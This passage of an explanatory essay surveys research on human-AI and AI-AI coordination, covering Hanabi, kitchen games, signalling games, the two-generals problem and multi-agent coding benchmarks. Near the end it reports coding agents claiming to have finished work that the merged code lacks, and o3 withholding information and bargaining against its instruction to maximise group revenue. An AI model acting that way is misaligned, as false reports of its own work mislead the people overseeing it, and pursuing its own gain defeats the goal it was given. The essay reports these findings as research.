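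They compared this agent with two others in three kitchens. With one person, it scored significantly higher than both in a kitchen where food had to pass along a chain, with 251 points against 217 and 174. With two people, it scored significantly higher than both in a kitchen where the cooks depended on each other for supplies, with 479 points against 435 and 423. They report no significant advantage over both rivals in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. People still trusted the agent less than their human teammate.

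### Convention, trust and skill

Suppose an agent gives a Hanabi hint and the person then loses a card. This could happen for several reasons:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Failure of convention** | The person took the hint to mean "play this card", but the agent only meant to describe it. |
| **Over-reliance** | The person followed the hint even though the cards in view showed that the play would fail. |
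| **Distrust** | The hint was good, but the person ignored it and played something else. |
| **Lack of skill** | The person forgot which card the hint was about. |

Changing the partner can help tell these apart. Someone who forgets hints will lose cards with any partner, but a failure of convention should disappear when the partner follows the same rule. That is why it is useful to compare how the same people play with Full and with Outer. Explaining the agent's rule should also fix a failure of convention, but it won't improve a poor memory.

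If an agent repeatedly fails to act on a person's hints because it can't interpret them, the person may conclude that it is incompetent and stop giving useful hints. Explaining the convention may then not be enough, because the person also has to be willing to try again.

The same distinctions matter in decision support, where a program recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Both can have the same goal of getting as many answers right as possible. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the program improves after people have learned when to trust it.

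Suppose a doctor and a program review 100 scans, 80 routine and 20 unusual. The program gets every routine scan right and every unusual one wrong. The doctor has noticed this, so she accepts its answers on routine scans and judges the unusual ones herself, getting 18 of the 20 right. An update then makes the program better at unusual scans but slightly worse at routine ones.

| | Old program | New program |
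|---|---|---|
| **Routine scans the program gets right** | 80 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| **Unusual scans the program gets right** | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| **Program's accuracy alone** | 80% | 90% |
| **Team's accuracy if the doctor keeps her old rule** | 80 + 18 = 98% | 74 + 18 = 92% |

The program has improved by 10 percentage points, and the team has got worse by 6. The doctor's rule was exactly right for the old program, and nobody told her that it had stopped working. An observer who looked only at the six new errors would think she was relying on the program too much. Her rule settles who handles which cases, as a convention would, but it isn't quite a convention in Lewis's sense, because the program doesn't expect anything of her.

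Bansal and colleagues found this effect in an online experiment in which people decided whether to accept a simulated program's recommendations. Teams did worse when an update made the program more accurate but introduced errors where people had learned to trust it. More accurate updates without such new errors helped them. The researchers call an update fully compatible if the new program is right wherever the old one was. In the example, the new program is right on 74 of the 80 scans that the old one got right, so its compatibility is 92.5%.

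They also found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They then added a penalty for new errors to the training objective, which lets designers choose how much accuracy to give up to keep people's expectations valid. Designers could also warn users about the change, which would be easier if the new errors were simple to describe.

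*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

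Combining people and AI helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. Many people apparently couldn't tell when they should defer. They may have overruled good advice because they distrusted it, accepted bad advice because they trusted it too much, or lacked the skill to tell good advice from bad. The averages don't separate these causes or show how often an outdated or mistaken expectation about the AI caused the problem. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved much weaker systems than people use now. But a stronger AI won't necessarily make the combination work, because people who are no better at knowing when to overrule it will have more good advice to wrongly reject.

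## How language-model agents coordinate with strangers

Most of the agents that people played with in these experiments had trained on a single game. A language-model agent can instead play from a written description of the game, and it brings habits and knowledge from the text it trained on. Two University of Oxford studies from November 2026 tested whether such agents can coordinate with strangers, and their results seem to conflict. Hayler and colleagues found that strong models often failed even in tiny games. Chirra and colleagues found that, in two much harder games, newer models beat every earlier method in the comparison. Shashank Reddy Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both studies.

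### Two natural meanings for one light

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and the current situation, and the model chooses a move each time it has to act. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program for both roles before the game starts. The researchers told the model that its partner could be an independently developed agent and that it should aim for a high score with such partners.

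In Cat and Dog, one of the nine main games, Alice can spend points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or use a free light whose meaning they have never agreed on. Removing the wall earns a safe 5 points. In one game, with Gemini 3 Pro as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote that the light was risky because there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. It then turned the light on for a cat because "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 decided that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog, as a kind of warning. It never considered passing, and the pair lost 10 points.

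Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. When Hayler and colleagues repeated the test with some newer models, the twelve pairings of different models averaged about 2.9, though each pairing played only five games.

Some text agents used the light in a way that couldn't have worked with any partner. Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times in the same situation. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was. This is probably because a text agent only has to choose a move for the animal it sees, and turning the light on seems a sensible way to signal either one. A code agent has to write down a move for both animals, so the mistake is easy to notice.

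The code agents wrote consistent codes. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs by different models played together. Some models listed the words as "cat, dog" and "on, off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat.

GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with one another and −3.03 with programs by other models. Inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same method, would therefore have suggested that GPT-5.2 had solved the game. Wolski and colleagues found this test reliable for Other-Play, which is designed to remove arbitrary habits, but a language model can repeat the same arbitrary habit in every run.

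Models also disagreed about who should go first. One game copies a filmed incident in which two Waymo robotaxis met at a narrow passage and each kept giving way. In the game, two players have to pass each other in a tunnel whose middle is too narrow for both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first. When the two programs play together, both wait if Claude's is heading right, and both block the middle if GPT-5.2's is.

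Names and labels sometimes helped agents coordinate. In a small card game with a safe option worth 8 and two codes worth 10 each, nearly all the code agents matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 in this game, more than an agent that avoids conventions could score. In another game, one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

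### Changing the wording, the partner and the reasoning effort

Renaming the signals in Cat and Dog doesn't affect the payoffs, but it changed the models' choices. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B, a small model that had almost always removed it, did so less often and sometimes ended the game for 1 point instead. Translating the rules into German made that change larger. German would also break an alphabetical code, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

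Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This should make a code safer, because a model with a stable idea of which code is natural could expect its copy to share it. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but with the new instruction it did so in about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light and his guess would earn 0 on average. Most of the models had no consistent convention, but they behaved as if they could rely on one.

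GPT-5 mini, a small model, coordinated worse when it reasoned longer, averaging 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. With more effort, it more often invented a convention in its written reasoning and assumed that its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort are too uncertain to show a trend.

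Newer models gave mixed results. This is how often they removed the wall when playing Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B also played the safe plan much more reliably than the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These comparisons cover only Alice's choices, not the resulting scores. Nothing in the study suggests that the newest models share a code, though signalling would be the better move if they did.

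### Short written principles

Hayler and colleagues tried to fix these failures with what they call a coordination-friendly definition, a few sentences of general advice that developers could agree to put in every agent's instructions. Under their hand-written version, the agent must reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To spot one, the agent checks whether an equivalent code could replace the signals and whether similar players could swap roles.

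In Cat and Dog, every pair of newer models scored exactly 5 when their instructions included the definition. Hayler and colleagues also showed the models worked examples of good coordination in other games. The average score rose from about 2.9 to 4.8, but individual pairings still ranged from −1 to 7.

The definition had less welcome effects in other games. Here two text agents built on the same model play together:

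| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With definition | GPT-5.2 | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| **Ten rounds of a similar game** | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| **Ten rounds with scrambled signals** | 82.0 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
| **Brittle Bridge** | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

In the ten-round games, the players learn the correct answer after each round, so they can establish a code early and use it for the rest of the game. With the definition, the agents chose the safe option nearly every time. This under-coordination lowered Grok's score by almost half in the first of these games. But Hayler and colleagues count a ten-round game as a failure only if it scores 49.5 or less, and by that measure the definition helped, reducing Grok's failures from 4% to zero.

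Copies of one model are not strangers to each other, however. When different models wrote programs for the same ten-round game, the programs averaged 25 points together, half of what the safe option guarantees. Players in this game use a square or a circle to signal a blue or red lever. Grok's program paired the shapes with the colors in the order the instructions listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini's paired them in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek's used a square to mean "the same lever as last time". The definition raised the average to 36. A rule against arbitrary codes can therefore lower scores a lot with a familiar partner and still raise them with an unfamiliar one.

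In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One of them has to go first, but the definition discourages choosing a leader arbitrarily. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because the players kept waiting for each other. Its average score still improved, since players lose 1,000 points for a collapse and only 1 point for each turn they wait.

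The definition helped code agents less, reducing the gap between self-play and cross-play only in Cat and Dog and the game with the red arrow. In the card game where alphabetical order had worked well, it led the agents to give up that convention even though they shared it, and the score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite definitions, keeping those that improved cross-play between Grok's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. In the winning version, an agent should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. This version is about a third as long as the hand-written definition and helped Grok more when Grok played as a text agent. The gains for other models were modest, and neither definition improved the text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

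Hayler and colleagues think it is better to play too safely than to rely on a code that may fail badly. That is reasonable in Cat and Dog, but less reasonable over ten rounds with feedback.

### Two hours to write a program

Chirra and colleagues worked with later models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They gave each model two hours and its company's standard coding tools. The model wrote a program, ran games between the program and a copy of itself, and used the results to revise it. The model couldn't see the game's source code, use the internet or test its program against anyone else's.

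The model's instructions were to aim for a high score with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. It kept the version of its program that it judged most likely to work with strangers, even if another version had a better self-play score. That program then played without the model's help. Each model did this six times from a fresh start, with differently worded instructions.

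The first test was OvercookedV2, the kitchen game in which only one cook can see the recipe. These are cross-play scores between programs from separate runs of the same model:

| Layout | Best earlier method compared | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| **Demo Cook Wide** | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| **Grounded Coordination Simple** | 46 | 137 | 134 |
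| **Grounded Coordination Ring** | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple** | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide** | 23 | 177 | 218 |

MATE, an attention-sharing method not in this comparison, averaged 132 in the first layout. In most layouts, the two models' programs did nearly as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. In the last layout, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 in self-play and 218 in cross-play.

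In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs presses the recipe button, which carries a penalty, when the pot is empty and a new dish has to start, or when its partner is adding the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast its partner works so that it doesn't take the penalty twice for the same information.

In the Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens, another of Astra's programs works out a code during play, roughly as follows:

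1. The cook who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook adds to the pot.
2. It records what each marker led the other cook to do, and reuses markers that produced the right dish.
3. If nothing happens for about 32 steps, it tries another marker.
4. The cook who doesn't know the recipe also learns. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, it treats the change as a correction and revises what it thinks the marker means.

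In a different program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, only the receiving cook adapts. It tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's behavior, including that the partner isn't signalling at all, and updates their probabilities around each delivery. This is close to Bayesian updating over partner types, except that the model wrote the list of types itself.

Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote imitation strangers to test its program. In one run, it checked whether a partner moving at half speed would make the program abandon a good code too early. It also found that the program couldn't work with a partner that signals by the number of markers, and revising the program didn't fix this.

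The second test was Yokai, in which two players privately inspect hidden cards and move them until each color forms a connected group. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. In a harder version with imperfect memory, the two models scored 6.5 and 6.9, while earlier methods scored close to 0. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

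Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai set-up where Chirra and colleagues tested this, cross-play scores between different models were higher than the best earlier result between runs of a single method. Astra and Fable were the best pairing. These cross-play scores are stronger evidence of coordination with strangers than the inter-seed scores, since GPT-5.2's programs in Cat and Dog coordinated with one another but not with other models' programs.

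The same models can also produce private codes. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximize self-play scores instead, the gap between self-play and cross-play grew, and it was larger for more capable models. Greater ability makes a model better at producing whichever kind of program it is told to write, so it doesn't lead to robust conventions by itself.

### Checking for memorized answers

Researchers had published the OvercookedV2 layouts in 2025, so the models might already have learned good solutions. Chirra and colleagues asked them to name and draw the six layouts and describe the difficulty each one poses. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them or explain how to coordinate in them. The Claude models named all six, but no model drew any of them exactly right. Astra's programs still beat every earlier method in the comparison.

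The researchers then built two new layouts:

| New layout | Ordinary self-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block Grid, self-play** | 90 | 74 | 76 |
| **Block Grid, cross-play** | 31 | 66 | 64 |
| **Pipeline Cook, self-play** | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| **Pipeline Cook, cross-play** | 36 | 77 | 75 |

In Block Grid, the self-play agent did better than the models with its own copy and far worse with strangers.

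Memorized solutions can't explain results in new kitchens. The models may still have learned useful general ideas from research on coordination, such as watching for feedback or avoiding arbitrary codes, but the questions about particular layouts wouldn't detect this.

### Hanabi with written conventions

Language models had already shown some ability to cooperate with different models in Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed one Grok 3 Mini player with o4-mini players. Teams of Grok 3 Mini alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Self-play agents, by contrast, often do far worse in mixed teams. The evidence for language models is preliminary, though, and comes from one pair of fairly weak models.

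Chirra and colleagues tested stronger models with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: the programs that Dizdarević and colleagues had trained on human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot. Hanabi enthusiasts wrote this bot to follow the first level of the H-group conventions, which many human players use. In some runs, the models also received a written guide to those conventions.

| Agent | With its own copy | With other runs | With human-trained partners | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
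|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, given the guide** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Hybrid, from Claude Fable 5.1** | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| **Hybrid, from GPT-6 Astra** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

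Off-belief learning scored only about 5 when paired with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without the guide and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. When part of the convention can be written down, a model can turn the text into a program that follows it, so the two partners don't have to train together.

The guide also enabled agents to use the finesse, which none of the off-belief learning agents that Fukushima and Puphal studied had learned. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never tried a finesse without the guide. With the guide, they started one at 43% of opportunities and completed it at 32%, though these opportunities arose on only about 0.4% of turns.

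Weaker models couldn't use the guide well. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 without the guide to 1.54 with it. Even Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower with the human-trained partners when it had the guide. Those partners learned from people who combined conventions in different ways, so strict first-level play may not have suited them.

The programs also scored well below neural networks in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of hints implies. Their hybrid method lets a network learn that part. The network trains by self-play with high entropy, and at each move it also pays a penalty for disagreeing with the program:

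total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × (−log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the move the program would make. The penalty is about 0.02 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.46 when *p* is 0.1. The network can still choose a different move if the reward is high enough, but the penalty pushes it toward the program's conventions rather than new ones.

The hybrids nearly matched the best networks in self-play and had the highest scores with both kinds of partner. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself.

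### Why the two studies differ

Part of the answer is newer models. Hayler and colleagues had each code agent write its program in a single reply. Chirra and colleagues repeated their own tests that way, and GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten set-ups. These are the inter-seed cross-play scores in three of them:

| Game and method | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
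|---|---|---|---|
| **Demo Cook Wide, single reply** | 7 | 76 | 186 |
| **Demo Cook Wide, revised** | 110 | 162 | 211 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide, single reply** | 14 | 101 | 185 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide, revised** | 4 | 202 | 177 |
| **Hanabi, single reply** | 7.0 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| **Hanabi, revised** | 13.2 | 18.7 | 19.4 |

Repeated revision usually helped too, beating a single reply in 25 of 30 combinations of model and game. The coding tools made little difference without feedback, since the first program a model submitted beat a single reply in only 8 of the 30. Astra gained less from revision than the weaker models in several games, and in one kitchen its revised programs did slightly worse.

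But GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. It nearly always gambled on the light as a text agent in Cat and Dog, but as a code agent in Grounded Coordination Simple, it scored 130 with strangers in a single reply. Ordinary self-play agents had relied on private codes and averaged −55 in the same setting.

The payoffs may be part of the reason. In the kitchen, a correct dish earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20 and pressing the button loses 5. If each dish needs one press, using the button leaves 15 points per dish. A private code that the partner reads correctly with probability *q* earns an average of 20*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 20, which is more than 15 only if *q* is above 7/8. In Cat and Dog, the light is worth using if *q* is above 3/4, and removing the wall means giving up half the prize, which the models may have been more reluctant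 to do.

The tasks also differ in how much a partner reveals. A cook in OvercookedV2 can watch what its partner does and adjust, and many of the best programs depend on this. Adapting wouldn't help in Cat and Dog, which ends after one guess, before an agent can discover that it has misread the light.

Both sets of code agents were warned in their instructions against incompatible conventions, so the warning is unlikely to explain the difference. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their coding agents on Cat and Dog or the other small games, which would have been the most direct way to find out how much has changed.

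### Shared training data and partners that are not people

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which may give them a common culture that separately trained game-playing agents lack. A model that already knows how people play has a large advantage over one that has to invent its own conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 probably benefited from this knowledge when it scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot before it had the guide. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed the model on the H-group conventions, it earned 86% of the points for recalling them and 69% for applying them to example hands.

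Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help independent programs coordinate, but they didn't try to measure how much. People also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean, so it's fair for programs to use it too. But it limits how far the results apply to partners with a different background. Two programs written by Astra and Fable may agree on where to stand in a kitchen for reasons that a person, or a robot trained without human text, wouldn't share.

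A shared background can also make a partner look for a meaning that isn't there. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, a player has to show one of its cards to indicate a card in its partner's hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C to indicate its partner's 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands, found that 1C was the second kind of card in Claude's hand, and picked the second kind in its own, which was 2A. Most people would have picked the matching card. Text agents usually did too, and their overall scores were similar to those of humans, but code agents often wrote elaborate sorting rules and did badly.

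None of the partners in Chirra and colleagues' study were live people. The Will-Hanabi bot applies its conventions consistently, while a person may forget a hint, combine rules from different groups or stop trusting a partner after a bad play. The human-trained programs are closer to people but can't become frustrated or ask for an explanation. The Yokai comparison was with people playing each other, not people playing the programs. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in the real world.

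## Why being able to talk does not always solve it

Claude and Grok picked different cards because Claude could only show a card and rely on Grok to interpret it. If Claude could have written "take 1C", they would probably have matched. Many coordination problems look trivial when the participants can talk. If one driver says "I'm keeping left", the other can keep left too. If two people have to pick the same door out of ten identical ones, one word raises their chance of matching from 1 in 10 to near certainty.

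Talk should work especially well between partners with identical goals because, unlike a hunter in Aumann's stag hunt, neither can gain by lying. If a driver says "left" and then goes right, both drivers are worse off. So the listener has good reason to believe the announcement, and once the listener acts on it, the speaker has good reason to stick to it.

Two announcements can be worse than one, because if both drivers speak at once and each names a side at random, they contradict each other half the time. They could follow a rule that the driver heading north decides, but both would need to know that rule.

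The argument that talking solves coordination problems also depends on several conditions. The partners have to notice that they have something to settle. The message has to arrive while the listener can still act on it, and it has to mean the same thing to both of them. The speaker also needs some assurance that the listener received it.

### Two generals and a lost messenger

A small doubt about whether a message arrived can apparently prevent coordination. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one of them knows which. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) illustrates the problem using two generals on separate hilltops who can defeat an unprepared enemy only by attacking together.

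The first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a messenger to the second general, who sends back a confirmation. The first general confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

Suppose the enemy is prepared 10% of the time and each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each general gets 1 for joining a successful attack, −10 for joining a failed one and 0 for staying put. An attack fails if the enemy is prepared or if only one general attacks.

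1. If the second general hears nothing, the enemy is prepared with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. He stays put.
2. If the first general sends a message and gets no confirmation, either his message or the confirmation got lost. The chance that it was his message is 1 / 1.99, or about 50.3%. In that case he would attack alone, so attacking earns at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 10 ≈ −4.5. He stays put too.
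3. If the second general sends a confirmation and hears nothing more, it is again slightly more likely than not that the first general never got it. He stays put.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither general ever attacks.

After a dozen successful messages, both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, and both know that the other knows. They still lack common knowledge, because the chain of "he knows that I know" always stops somewhere.

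Morris and Shin point out that the generals would do much better with one message and no confirmation. The first general would then be 99% sure that his message had arrived, and attacking would earn him 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average. Confirmations cause trouble here because a missing one gives him a new reason for doubt.

The generals also don't have identical goals, since a general who attacks alone bears the whole loss. Morris and Shin consider a version in which both get −10 if only one attacks an unprepared enemy. Suppose the second general attacks whenever he receives the first message. If the first general hears nothing back, attacking still earns him about −4.5 on average, but staying put now earns about −5.0, because there is a 49.7% chance that the other is attacking alone. He therefore attacks, and the chain of doubt never starts. When the enemy is unprepared, they coordinate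 99% of the time, even with the confirmations that caused trouble before.

"Never attack" remains an equilibrium, so the generals still need a rule for what to do when a message arrives. But a designer can give two programs that rule in advance. Morris and Shin argue that coordinating with high probability is fairly easy for agents that reliably follow such rules.

Real agents rarely need certainty to coordinate. Morris and Shin describe a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in which everyone believes a fact with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone else does so, and so on. In games with a limited number of actions, agents can coordinate when *p* is high enough, even if it is below 1.

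Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. But when partners share every payoff, I think the result is a weak reason to doubt that talking solves the problem, and misunderstood messages are a more serious one.

### Reading the same coordinates differently

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a task with a single shared goal. Each agent received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but they could describe the maze however they liked.

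A pair's score depended on how close it got to the goal. If the shortest route had ten steps and the pair stopped three steps short, it scored 0.7. The researchers tested 32 models, each paired with a copy of itself and also working alone with both half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse in pairs than alone.

One pair of Grok 3 agents failed partly because of a mismatch in notation. The first agent wrote positions as (row, column), while its copy read them as (column, row). The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same either way, so the agents seemed to agree. But the open square that the first agent called (1, 2) was a wall on the second agent's reading. (The first agent also wrongly described a hidden square as open, so notation wasn't the only problem.)

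The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining the coordinates, giving the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map symbols but proposed no way of naming squares. When the two worked together, they averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message before a second copy of the weaker model took its place. Scores rose substantially. When o3 wrote that message, it had seen only its own half of the map, so it couldn't have given away the solution. Bringing in o3 later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the style the weaker models were already using.

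Talking also lets partners repair a misunderstanding. In one conversation, Grok 3 mini proposed a legal move and Gemini 2.5 Flash objected. Grok restated what each of them knew about the squares involved and asked whether they now agreed. Gemini then corrected its mistake. In Cat and Dog, partners have no such chance to correct a wrong reading of the light.

### Shorthand between partners

People who keep talking about the same things stop explaining their terms from scratch. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs asked one person to describe a set of abstract figures so that a partner could put them in the right order. Each pair did the task six times, using about 41 words per figure the first time and about 8 the last. A long description of someone ice skating with both arms out in front became "the ice skater".

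This shorthand is a convention, since another name would have worked as well. It can confuse a newcomer, much as a private code confuses a new teammate in Hanabi. But the first partner saw how it developed, and can ask about it if it stops making sense.

Language models seem to be worse at creating such shorthand than at following it. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested models on a similar picture game in 2024. Some could follow descriptions that grew shorter, but the models didn't shorten their own unless prompted. The researchers built the test from recorded human conversations, and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about how current models talk with people. Davidson and colleagues' agents picked up their partners' notation, which suggests that adopting a convention is not the main difficulty.

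### Coding agents that agree on the wrong thing

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to edit overlapping or related code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features.

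Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Each agent knew only its own feature at the start, so their goals were compatible but not strictly identical. However, a task counted as a success only if both features worked.

Letting agents message each other significantly reduced editing conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, often to agree on who would edit which lines. Such agreements prevent conflicting edits but don't ensure that the finished code works. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use, and hadn't noticed that they needed to.

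When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. This doesn't prove that an early plan prevents conflicts, since agents may find it easier to plan an easy task, but pairs that planned early were less likely to have conflicts at most levels of difficulty.

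Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find out what had gone wrong:

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong expectations** | 42% | One agent explained where it would add some code, and the other worked as if that code wouldn't exist. |
| **Broken commitments** | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported it finished, but the merged program didn't contain it. |
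| **Poor communication** | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

So in about three-quarters of these failures, the main problem was an agent not using information it had or breaking a promise, rather than a missing message.

Working on separate copies of the code made matters worse, because an agent couldn't check its partner's claim by reading the partner's code. Human programmers can usually inspect one another's work before merging it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should paste the relevant code into their messages so that a partner has something to check.

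In successful runs, agents sometimes did much the same thing with words. They named exact line ranges, confirmed who would do what, or offered a choice between two complete plans, but such exchanges were rare. Adding agents also made coordination harder. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### When agents don't pass on what they know

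An agent may also have useful information and not send it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running the same model, played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, and other agents held most of them. A public directory showed who had what. Agents could ask for any number of pieces and send copies without losing their own.

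Every agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple script completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks promptly. Copies of o3 completed only 17% as many, while copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. Across the eight models tested, general ability did not predict how many tasks were completed, although eight is a small sample.

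To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program made all the necessary requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. These are the results as a percentage of the script's score:

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
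|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When help was automatic, o3 did almost as well as the script, so it could evidently ask for information and finish tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, in that it usually helped when asked but was bad at getting what it needed.

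Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini failed mainly because they withheld information. The evidence is good for o3, whose private reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39% of cases, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 wrote "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although senders always kept the information they sent. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output.

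I find the evidence that o3-mini refused to help less convincing. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests. That program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have failed to keep up with the messages, and the test can't fully distinguish that from refusing to help.

Each agent earned its own revenue from the tasks it submitted, and o3 often bargained as if its own revenue were what mattered. Its failure therefore isn't miscoordination in the strict sense. Agents given the same instruction can still act on different goals.

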